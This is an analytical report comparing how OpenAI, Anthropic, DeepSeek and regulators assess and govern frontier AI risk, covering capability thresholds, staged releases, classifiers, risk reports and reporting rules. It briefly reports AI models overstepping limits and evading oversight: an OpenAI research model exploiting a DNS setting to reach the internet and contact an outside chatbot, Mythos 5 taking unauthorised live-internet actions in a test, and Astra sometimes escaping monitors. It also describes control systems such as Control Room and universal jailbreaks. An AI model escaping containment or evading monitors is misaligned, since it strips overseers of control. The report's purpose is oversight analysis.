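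Writing new tests late can be good practice, because the model can't have trained on them, and OpenAI did this for two of its alignment tests. But the critics are right that choosing the pass mark late is a problem, because the company may already know roughly how the model will score. OpenAI published Astra's 91.5% refusal rate but no minimum that Astra had to reach, so outsiders can't tell whether 80% would have delayed the release. Later in September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol with a rate of 79.8% on the same test, but it rated Sol only High in cybersecurity. OpenAI presumably wanted a higher rate from a Critical model, but hasn't said how much higher.

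### Another pause in September

On 20 September, 17 days after Astra's release, another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, it exploited a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the model used this route to contact an outside chatbot, and that a second model, monitoring the training, detected the contact. Training resumed on 1 October. The pause was OpenAI's second in three months. The first followed the Hugging Face break-in.

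In both cases OpenAI stopped because of what its models had done rather than because of a capability rating. It had released Astra with a Critical rating because it believed the model would mostly respect its limits and safeguards would catch the exceptions. In September a safeguard caught an exception, but only after the model had reached the internet.

### Safety cases and staged reviews

On 28 September, while training of its most capable models was still paused, OpenAI argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, meaning full, evidence-based arguments about risk. OpenAI called this an aspiration and doubted that safety cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard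 to predict.

The Insider reports that OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research task in which a model acts as an agent. The article also describes Control Room, a system OpenAI announced on 9 November for stopping such tasks. Each task has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before the model can respond. Control Room denies permission if someone has stopped the task.

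Stopping a task takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly, and OpenAI wants to reduce this delay to zero. The delay starts only when a person or a monitor decides to intervene, so the system doesn't help with misbehaviour that neither notices. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests until it works again. At the time of the announcement, this applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

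On 18 November OpenAI set out its safety measures in three stages:

- During research, it contains models in isolated environments. IT之家 adds that these no longer have live access to the internet.
- Before and during internal use, it tests a model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. The risk rises at this stage, because employees can give a model access to the internet, company messages and code.
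- For public release, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

Version 2 of the framework also required safeguards during development, but only for a model rated Critical. The staged approach requires an alignment check before any model gets wider access, so a model with a modest cyber rating could still fail to advance. This would have been useful in July, when OpenAI's models were rated only High and the harm happened during a test.

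OpenAI still runs these reviews itself, though it is giving outsiders more access. On 16 November it signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

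thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had pledged in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI instead gives each assessor what it needs for a particular project. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

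## Claude Mythos and Fable: one model with two levels of access

OpenAI released Astra under one name and varied what each customer could get from it, whereas Anthropic uses a different name for each of its two levels of access. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which it announced on 9 June 2026, have the same parameters. A small number of vetted partners get Mythos, with the relevant safeguards lifted. The public gets Fable, with filters that block advanced work in biology and cybersecurity. A ranking by capability would rank the two equally, so almost all the difference in their threat value comes from who can use them and how well the filters work.

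### From Mythos Preview to Fable

Anthropic at first withheld this kind of model from the public. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software, because it considered the model's skill at hacking too dangerous for general release. Early access lets the people who maintain software repair flaws before attackers have a comparable tool.

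The UK's AISI tested Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs at first and 6 of 10 in later testing. Ten runs are too few to prove an improvement. If the true rate had been 45% both times, a gap of three or more would still occur about a quarter of the time. But even the lower rate is worrying if an attacker can retry. An overseer would also want to know whether anyone was defending the network, because a real company's staff might notice the first failed attempt.

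According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026), Anthropic announced on 28 May that it would soon offer all customers models with comparable hacking skill. The company claimed "swift progress" on safeguards but had not decided that the skill was harmless.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes those safeguards. Fable's filters, or classifiers, screen for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work on building frontier AI, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. When a classifier triggers in the Claude app, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app tells the user. Developers who use the programming interface get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. Fable therefore scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher on skills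 such as writing exploits.

Anthropic wanted to launch quickly, so it made the classifiers broad and put off making them more precise. thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the range of biology questions that trigger the switch is sometimes comically wide.

Fable is about as dangerous as Opus 4.8 while the filters work, and as dangerous as Mythos 5 when they fail. The danger also depends on how they fail. If a weapons project needs 20 forbidden answers and each request has an independent 50% chance of getting past the filters, only about one project in a million would get all 20 without retrying. A universal jailbreak, a trick that works on every request, would get all 20. Anthropic's evidence suggests that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

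According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page that archives the system card, access to both models was suspended on 12 June, three days after the launch, following an export-control directive from the US government. Anthropic said it was working to restore access, and it released updated versions of both models in September. If this account is right, the government made no exception for the version with safeguards.

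Google's restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon looks more like Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September Google withheld Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being. This prevents members of the public from jailbreaking the model, but also from using it for harmless purposes. The protection depends on how carefully Google chooses the few who get access.

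### Where the filters were not running

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in August. The company first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but did not run them on its contractors' chats until April 2026.

Testers are another exception, because they need a model without safeguards to measure what it can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an incident that AISI reported on 4 August. During one such test, on cybersecurity, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, to which AISI had deliberately given it access. The two product names therefore leave out a third level of access, for testers and some employees. A model's propensity matters most at this level because little else limits what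 it does.

Anthropic (2026) published notable cases of customer misuse that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and it was an attempt at illicit copying. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable was available for less than three months of that period, and the company can only report misuse that it noticed.

### Known weapons and new ones

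Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it, with the potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the few world-leading experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. A well-resourced team could then do the whole project without recruiting one of them.

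Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it finds this hard to establish with full confidence. The model scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test, well above the experts' average. It also designed workable DNA for 2 of 10 pathogens that got past at least one method of screening DNA orders. The laboratory trial with novices is a reason not to read too much into such scores, but assuming the worse case is the cautious choice.

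The company concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but it also said that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both statements can be true, because a model can help experts without being able to replace them.

This is the main evidence that Anthropic weighed:

| Evidence | Result | Points towards CB-2? |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise in plant biology | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams | Yes |
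| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Mythos 5 had the best median score and coped with misleading data | Yes |
| Expert red-teaming | Several experts got work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant | Yes |
| Planning a catastrophic attack | Five teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps | Mixed |
| Original ideas | Reviewers rarely saw an approach they considered new | No |
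| Judgement | The model carried out plans containing flaws it had itself detected | No |

Anthropic got its strongest signal from the plant exercise. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

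If Mythos 5 cancels out a specialist's advantage, that is close to what CB-2 describes. But there were only six teams, and if all had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places 20% of the time by luck. Every team had the model, so the time saved is the graders' estimate rather than a measurement. No one tried the teams' plans in a field.

The same limit applies to the weapons work, since Anthropic couldn't build the model's designs to see whether they worked. Anthropic also gave less weight to the good results because AI systems tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and because getting the best science out of a model still takes expertise. This is reasonable, but how much less weight to give them is a matter of judgement, and that judgement can decide whether a model near a threshold counts as crossing it. Anthropic acknowledges that the model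 is near the threshold and may already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

The verdict also depends on the wording of the threshold. The Next Web reports that CB-2 used to cover a model that could "significantly help", and that Anthropic changed this to "functionally substitute". On those words alone, Mythos 5 would seem to meet the old version, because Anthropic's own description of the model uses almost the same phrase. A decent argument for the change is that "significantly help" is vague enough to cover any good research tool, whereas an exercise can test whether a model substitutes for a specialist. Still, a reader who compares ratings from before and after the change could easily think that the danger had stayed the same when the threshold had changed.

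As well as relying on the verdict, Anthropic gave Fable new biology classifiers and offers Mythos 5's biological abilities only to vetted users. These measures work best against members of the public, whereas CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams. Anthropic says a sophisticated state that made a determined effort could have a significant chance of getting access to the unrestricted model, for example by stealing its parameters, but it doesn't think such states are currently making this a priority. It rates the risk of catastrophe from new weapons as low, but higher than for any of its earlier models.

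Outsiders contributed much of the evidence. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte probed the model for biological uplift, and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied unpublished data and graded the results. Independent experts graded the exercises with human teams. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination that the threshold was not crossed, and the outside checks did not cover that decision.

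Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, again describes one model with two levels of safeguards and claims improvements in novel scientific reasoning. A lack of original ideas was one of the two main reasons for keeping Mythos 5 below CB-2, so an overseer shouldn't apply the June verdict to the newer versions without new evidence.

### Risk reports and the weaker promise to pause

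Anthropic uses these ratings in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on catastrophic risk, which it rewrote as version 3 in February 2026. Under this policy, a system card covers a major new model and how it changes the existing assessment, while a risk report covers all the company's models together. The February risk report describes, for each biological threat model, what the AI models could do, the safeguards, the overall risk and what might come next.

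A risk report can also reveal dangers that a release document would miss. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes the 186-page August edition, which disclosed a model more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic had no plans to release. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, approves of how Anthropic estimated both the total risk from its models and the risk they add when other developers' models already exist. He also notes that the report covered events only up to 15 July, a month before it came out.

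The conclusions are mostly words such as "low" and "very low", which show the direction of a change but not its size. In August Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". For over two weeks in June, the summary of the Mythos 5 card had mistakenly given the alignment risk as "low", although the card's analysis concluded that it was "very low". A board member who read only the summary would have thought the rating had risen two months before Anthropic announced an increase.

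Outside review has been partial. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, can request an external review of a risk report but did not do so in August. METR (2026) reviewed one section of the February report, on the danger that AI would automate research, with access to some unpublished material. It found significant problems with the rigour of the argument and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. A long published analysis can therefore fail to justify its rating, though this doesn't mean METR thought the risk was high.

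Version 3 also weakened Anthropic's earlier promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Employees, investors and regulators can still cite a bad rating, even when it doesn't require a pause. At OpenAI, a Critical rating triggers a halt by default, though OpenAI decides when the halt can end.

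Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), defends the general approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November. He argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because the benefits are so large. He believes that a leading company can move the rest of the industry towards safer practices, since job candidates and customers favour companies that adopt them. He also believes that AI can be built safely, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

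thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he is confident that AI can be built safely, or why he would notice in time if it couldn't. He also worries that a company could satisfy a legal duty to write risk reports without being honest in them. Anthropic already has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for a California law. Nathan Calvin, another critic, objects that this framework has no binding rules on models used inside the company. In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, which covers their exchange, Amodei counters with costly decisions such as holding back Mythos and filtering biology requests aggressively. thezvi accepts that these were costly, though he thinks circumstances forced some of them.

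Amodei's examples are good evidence of how Anthropic has behaved, but weaker evidence of what it would do if a rating came back bad while a rival was a month behind. A binding commitment is meant for that case.

A dispute over AI research came close to such a test in November. In June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was below its threshold for automated research, partly because it saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. METR then spent months studying the company's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold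 for "dramatic acceleration".

The answer depends on whether one counts the whole speedup or only AI's share of it. If the pace has doubled and AI caused just over half of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.5 times what it was. Anthropic could then say that AI's contribution is still below a doubling, while Cotra could reasonably call the total speedup dramatic. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster.

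### The delays announced in November

In the same 30 November essay, Amodei announced several delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable systems. It had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Separately, it moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

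Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats the paused release and the six-week training delay as one delay, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* treats them as separate. The distinction matters because they had different causes. A specific weakness in the safeguards held up the releases. According to Amodei, no incident prompted the training delay. He said in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

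The paused releases follow from the way Anthropic sells its models. The classifiers separate Fable from Mythos, so if they can't keep up with a more capable model, the company has no safe public version to offer. Even if its rating of the model's capabilities is accurate, an overseer can't tell from it when the release can go ahead. The overseer also needs to know what standard the classifiers have to meet and how far short they fell.

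Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is using the extra time before training to move more than 100 additional employees to safety work and set up more secure computing clusters. It will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help develop the next one. Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and says it could grow if progress by January is disappointing. Anthropic held models back without a firm duty to do so, and at some disadvantage to itself, but because the pause was voluntary, it can also choose to resume.

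### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei had proposed in September that developers give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to doing so. It has since brought in METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Such access could help with the problems above. An outside reviewer usually gets only the finished argument, but an evaluator inside the company might see classifier failures before a release or learn that a safety team had disagreed with a rating.

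In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says that six embedded researchers are too few to audit a frontier laboratory. They would have to read internal reviews, training records and incident reports while designing their own tests, and large banks get whole teams of resident examiners for comparable work. He wants the number of evaluators to grow with the models' capability.

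thezvi's doubt, as with OpenAI's evaluators, is about the access itself. He thinks that Anthropic hasn't fully delivered what it promised either, partly because it has trade secrets to protect. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, since details of a training method could help a rival and details of a jailbreak could help a criminal. A workable compromise would let evaluators see the sensitive material and publish whether it supports the company's rating, even where they can't publish the material itself.

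## European reporting rules and DeepSeek's conditions for downloadable models

OpenAI released Astra, and Anthropic released Fable, under rules that each company had written for itself. In the European Union, a developer must also justify a release to a regulator. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission (2025) states that developers who sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, can rely on its safety and security chapter to comply with the Act.

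### What a developer must tell the EU

Under the Code, a developer must always assess four risks and look for others that its model might pose:

- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, when people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
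- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The Code doesn't rank the four risks. For each one, the developer defines risk tiers based on measurable levels of capability, and at least one tier must be above the model's current capabilities. The developer then compares its test results with the tiers, allows a safety margin for uncertainty, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must add safeguards and assess the risk again before going ahead.

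METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, gives examples of tiers. A model reaches the cyber tier if it can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. It reaches the biological and chemical tier if it significantly raises non-experts' chances of making or using a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. But METR points out that the Code doesn't prescribe these definitions. Two companies could therefore set very different thresholds and both comply.

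In a later version that also draws on California's law, METR adds that it doesn't believe its template reduces risks to acceptable levels. It evidently thinks a company could write a document much like the one regulators want and still be unsafe.

The developer's main duty to the regulator is to send a model report to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model enters the EU market. The report describes the model, its tests and its safeguards. It must also explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one first. The developer must update the report when something seriously undermines the original reasoning, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models.

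Independent evaluators should also test the model, and the developer includes their reports. The Code makes an exception if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

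### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's framework of May 2026 shows how one company tries to comply. It is a public summary of a fuller document and also serves as the safety framework that California requires. OpenAI assesses the Code's four risks and counts a harm as severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

That bar is far lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. But OpenAI does not appear to have lowered the level of ability that triggers a response, because the upper two tiers for cyberattacks and for biological weapons repeat the framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. For example, if a model helped a gang use known methods to cause an outage costing $5 billion, the harm would be well above the new bar, but the model might still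 be in Tier 1, which includes "material technical assistance" to active cyber operations.

The loss-of-control tiers are more of an addition, because under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI only studies most of these abilities and sets no threshold for them. A Tier 2 model performs about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and can work alone for long periods, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls most of this exploratory. Astra sometimes escaped its monitors when OpenAI pushed it to, so whether such a model belongs in Tier 2 depends on how often it must succeed to count as "reliably" evading detection.

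OpenAI has no tiers for harmful manipulation. It estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks, but is still working out how to assess this one, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. An influence campaign involves many accounts and messages that a single test wouldn't show. But monitoring requires the company to see how people use the model.

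OpenAI's rule for deciding whether a risk is acceptable is fairly cautious. The company treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out.

OpenAI's promises about reporting give it more discretion. Every six months it will decide whether to update the report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. It also writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, which is weaker than the Code's default of independent testing. It usefully promises to publish material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days, so readers could see when a threshold had moved, as Anthropic's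 did when the company reworded CB-2.

### California and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would therefore not meet the definition, even though they would cost $2 billion in total. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of behaviour, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model evading its developer's control.

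Large developers have to publish a safety framework, release a transparency report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. They also have to send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally. Those summaries could be especially useful because the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, and system cards usually appear only at release.

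Illinois also requires audits, which California's law does not. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised. The audit is less useful if the company promised too little, because a developer that sets a very high threshold can follow its own rules perfectly.

### What makes a report checkable

A regulator who receives a 200-page report still needs a way to tell whether its conclusions follow from its tests. STREAM, a reporting standard researchers published in 2025 for tests of chemical and biological abilities, lists what a developer should disclose so that regulators can check this. It covers the test's design, how the developer tried to draw out the model's abilities, the human results used for comparison, and how the developer interpreted the outcome.

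Suppose a developer reports only that a model scored 63% on a test of laboratory knowledge and is therefore safe. A reader would need to know what the questions were like, how the developer graded the answers, and which step towards a weapon the questions represent. Without these details, 63% could mean that the model can fix a failed experiment or that it has memorised a textbook.

The reader would also need to know which version of the model was tested, what tools it had, and how many attempts it was allowed. The report should explain how the developer counted refusals, which made a large difference to Astra's score on one such test.

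Human results show whether a model's score is high, but they are useful only if the report includes who took the test, how many people took it, how long they had, and whether they answered the same questions as the model. To show uplift, the report also needs results from people working without the model. Anthropic's exercise on protecting rice had no such results.

A report should also state which result would have changed the developer's conclusion. OpenAI did this for Astra's laboratory test by setting a warning score, but not for its refusals of forbidden cyber requests. If a regulator could require only one item, I would choose this one, because it takes little work to provide and is hard to fake later if the developer has filed it in advance.

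A developer could meet every item on such a list and still run a poor test, but outsiders could at least see why it was poor. Many companies don't publish enough for outsiders to begin this check. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news article, cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies. The companies had published safety test results for only 3.6% of the models, or about 31.

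Some companies tested their models without telling the public. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post reported in *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* that DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for models that anyone can download, had tested its models for such risks internally.

### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published its conditions for releasing a model. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes the 12-page policy, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These match the Code's four risks, except that the policy leaves out radiological and nuclear risks.

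The document was no longer on DeepSeek's website the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which worked from copies other people had saved. The article gave no reason for the removal, so it isn't clear whether the policy still applies in that form.

DeepSeek assigns a model to one of three levels in each risk area by comparing it with other companies' models:

| Level | Ability in that risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
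|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | No release unless the red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) stresses that a model's level is set separately for each risk area, not by an overall ranking. A model with mediocre general scores could therefore be L3 in cyberattacks. Since nobody can download only the harmless part of a model, a single L3 area blocks the release of the whole model if the margin is missing.

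The red-line analysis follows a method from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Assessors start from unacceptable outcomes, then ask where someone would use the model, who might cause the harm, and which ability would make it possible. This is close to a threat model. DeepSeek also records the severity and likelihood of each harm, the uncertainty, and how much the model adds to existing risk, alone and together with others.

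When DeepSeek considers offering a model for download, it always tests the model without the filters that protect its online service. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that those filters don't come with the weights. The company also tests propensity, or how a model tends to behave, but a harmless tendency is less reassuring in a downloadable model because a user can train it away.

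Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that under DeepSeek's policy, approval for the online service doesn't automatically cover the download, or vice versa. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

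### A threshold that moves with other models

Comparing models is much easier than estimating how many people a model might kill. It is also sensible, because a weak model adds little danger if attackers can already download a stronger one. But it lets other developers move DeepSeek's thresholds by releasing stronger models.

Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the frontier scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 75 would be L2 and need a red-line analysis. If a careless rival then released the weights of a model that scored 78, the same DeepSeek model would fall to L1 and need only an ordinary assessment. The clause in OpenAI's framework about less careful rivals has a similar weakness, although OpenAI must publicly announce any change it makes.

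The boundary between L2 and L3 has a different problem, because many frontier models can't be downloaded. If a closed model raised the frontier from 80 to 95, a DeepSeek model that scored 82 would drop from L3 to L2. But publishing its weights would be about as dangerous as before, since attackers couldn't download the closed model. DeepSeek's record of cumulative risk might account for this, as might the red-line analysis that L2 still requires.

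The result also depends on how DeepSeek measures the frontier. Astra, for example, demonstrates attacks for vetted defenders far more often than for ordinary users. If DeepSeek measured only the public version of such models, it would underestimate the frontier and count more of its own models as L3, which would be safer than overestimating the frontier.

The safety margin is the strictest part of the policy, but also the hardest to check. According to the Bulgarian article, DeepSeek states that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. DeepSeek promises to document the margin internally. The model card should summarise the test results and the reasons for a release, but outsiders may still not learn how large the margin was or what DeepSeek considered sufficient.

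Suppose the red line is a 50% success rate on a set of intrusion tasks and a model achieves 35%, leaving a margin of 15 points. If outsiders could add 20 points with better tools and further training, that margin would be too small to keep the model below the line after release. The company could retest a hosted model and restrict it before it crossed the line, but could do nothing about downloaded copies.

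### Why a download changes the order

The ranking of a model's abilities by threat value can change when its weights become public, even if the abilities stay the same. In an invented example, a model's filters block almost all requests for help with a pathogen but fewer requests to find software flaws, because defenders make those requests too.

| Ability | Expected harm without filters | Share the filters prevent | Expected harm through an online service | Expected harm after a download |
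|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with making a pathogen | 100 | 99% | 1 | 100 |
| Finding software flaws | 20 | 70% | 6 | 20 |

An overseer should put software flaws first when the model is an online service, but the pathogen first when considering a download. A developer that decides to publish a hosted model's weights therefore can't simply reuse its system card. For example, if Anthropic published Fable's weights, everyone would in effect have Mythos.

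The developer also loses its ability to monitor downloaded copies for misuse. OpenAI can rely largely on monitoring to address manipulation because people use its models through OpenAI's own systems. DeepSeek can follow public reports about a downloaded model, accept complaints and forbid harmful uses in its licence, but it can't cut off access for someone running the model at home. The Commission couldn't recover those copies by ordering the model's withdrawal.

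Protection has to be part of the model itself, and for L2 models DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after release. METR's template includes the option of removing hazardous chemical and biological material from the training data, so that there is less dangerous knowledge to bring out later, but it rules out publishing the weights of a model that reaches its biological tier. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced steps to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models. This will also make those models less useful to people who look for flaws in order to fix them.

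Open weights let researchers examine a model directly, let a hospital keep patient data on its own computers, and free users from depending on a single supplier. DeepSeek cites all of these kinds of benefit and remains committed to publishing weights. But a developer can't undo publication, so waiting six months and keeping the option to publish later has some value even when a release would probably be safe.

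One company's decision to release an open-weight model can also lower the protection around many models at other companies. METR's template waives the security requirements for protecting a model's parameters if a more capable open-weight model is already available, because guarding a model achieves little when thieves can legally download a better one.

China's authorities have taken a growing interest in these risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the second version of China's AI safety governance framework as the country's first authoritative discussion of the risks from open weights. The Bulgarian article reports that a third version, from September 2026, contains a warning that the most powerful models could get around their safeguards and resist being shut down.

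### Who should set the thresholds

Under both the Code and DeepSeek's policy, the developer decides how much ability is too much. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues, including researchers from Oxford and the OECD, asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 whether this is a good idea. Scores run from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
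|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |

The first row has the lowest score of the 98 statements in the survey. The panels' popularity is a little less impressive because many respondents were academics or worked for civil society groups, and would have seats on the panels. Schuett and colleagues also report a practical objection from some participants, that members of the public may lack the technical knowledge to contribute much.

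One argument for leaving thresholds to developers is that they see a new ability first, can test versions without safeguards, and employ many of the people who understand the results. A list of cyber tests fixed by a regulator in 2024 would have measured Astra poorly. Developers can also act quickly, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra the day after its evaluators raised the alarm. A badly chosen legal threshold might take years to correct, and could block useful models while missing dangerous ones.

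The argument against letting companies judge their own models is that they profit from the result. The experts agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence thresholds (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below a limit (1.44). Even an honest team that has worked on a model for a year will find it easier to believe the evidence that it is safe, and the team can choose among several reasonable tests. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's management and from teams including safety, legal, product and operations. It can invite outside experts when necessary, but all its regular members work for the company that wants to release the model.

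程 reports that DeepSeek also commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate one version of its V4 Pro model independently, and that Concordia published the results in November. This is better than relying on the committee alone. But Concordia helped write the red-line method, so it may be less likely than another assessor to notice a flaw in the method.

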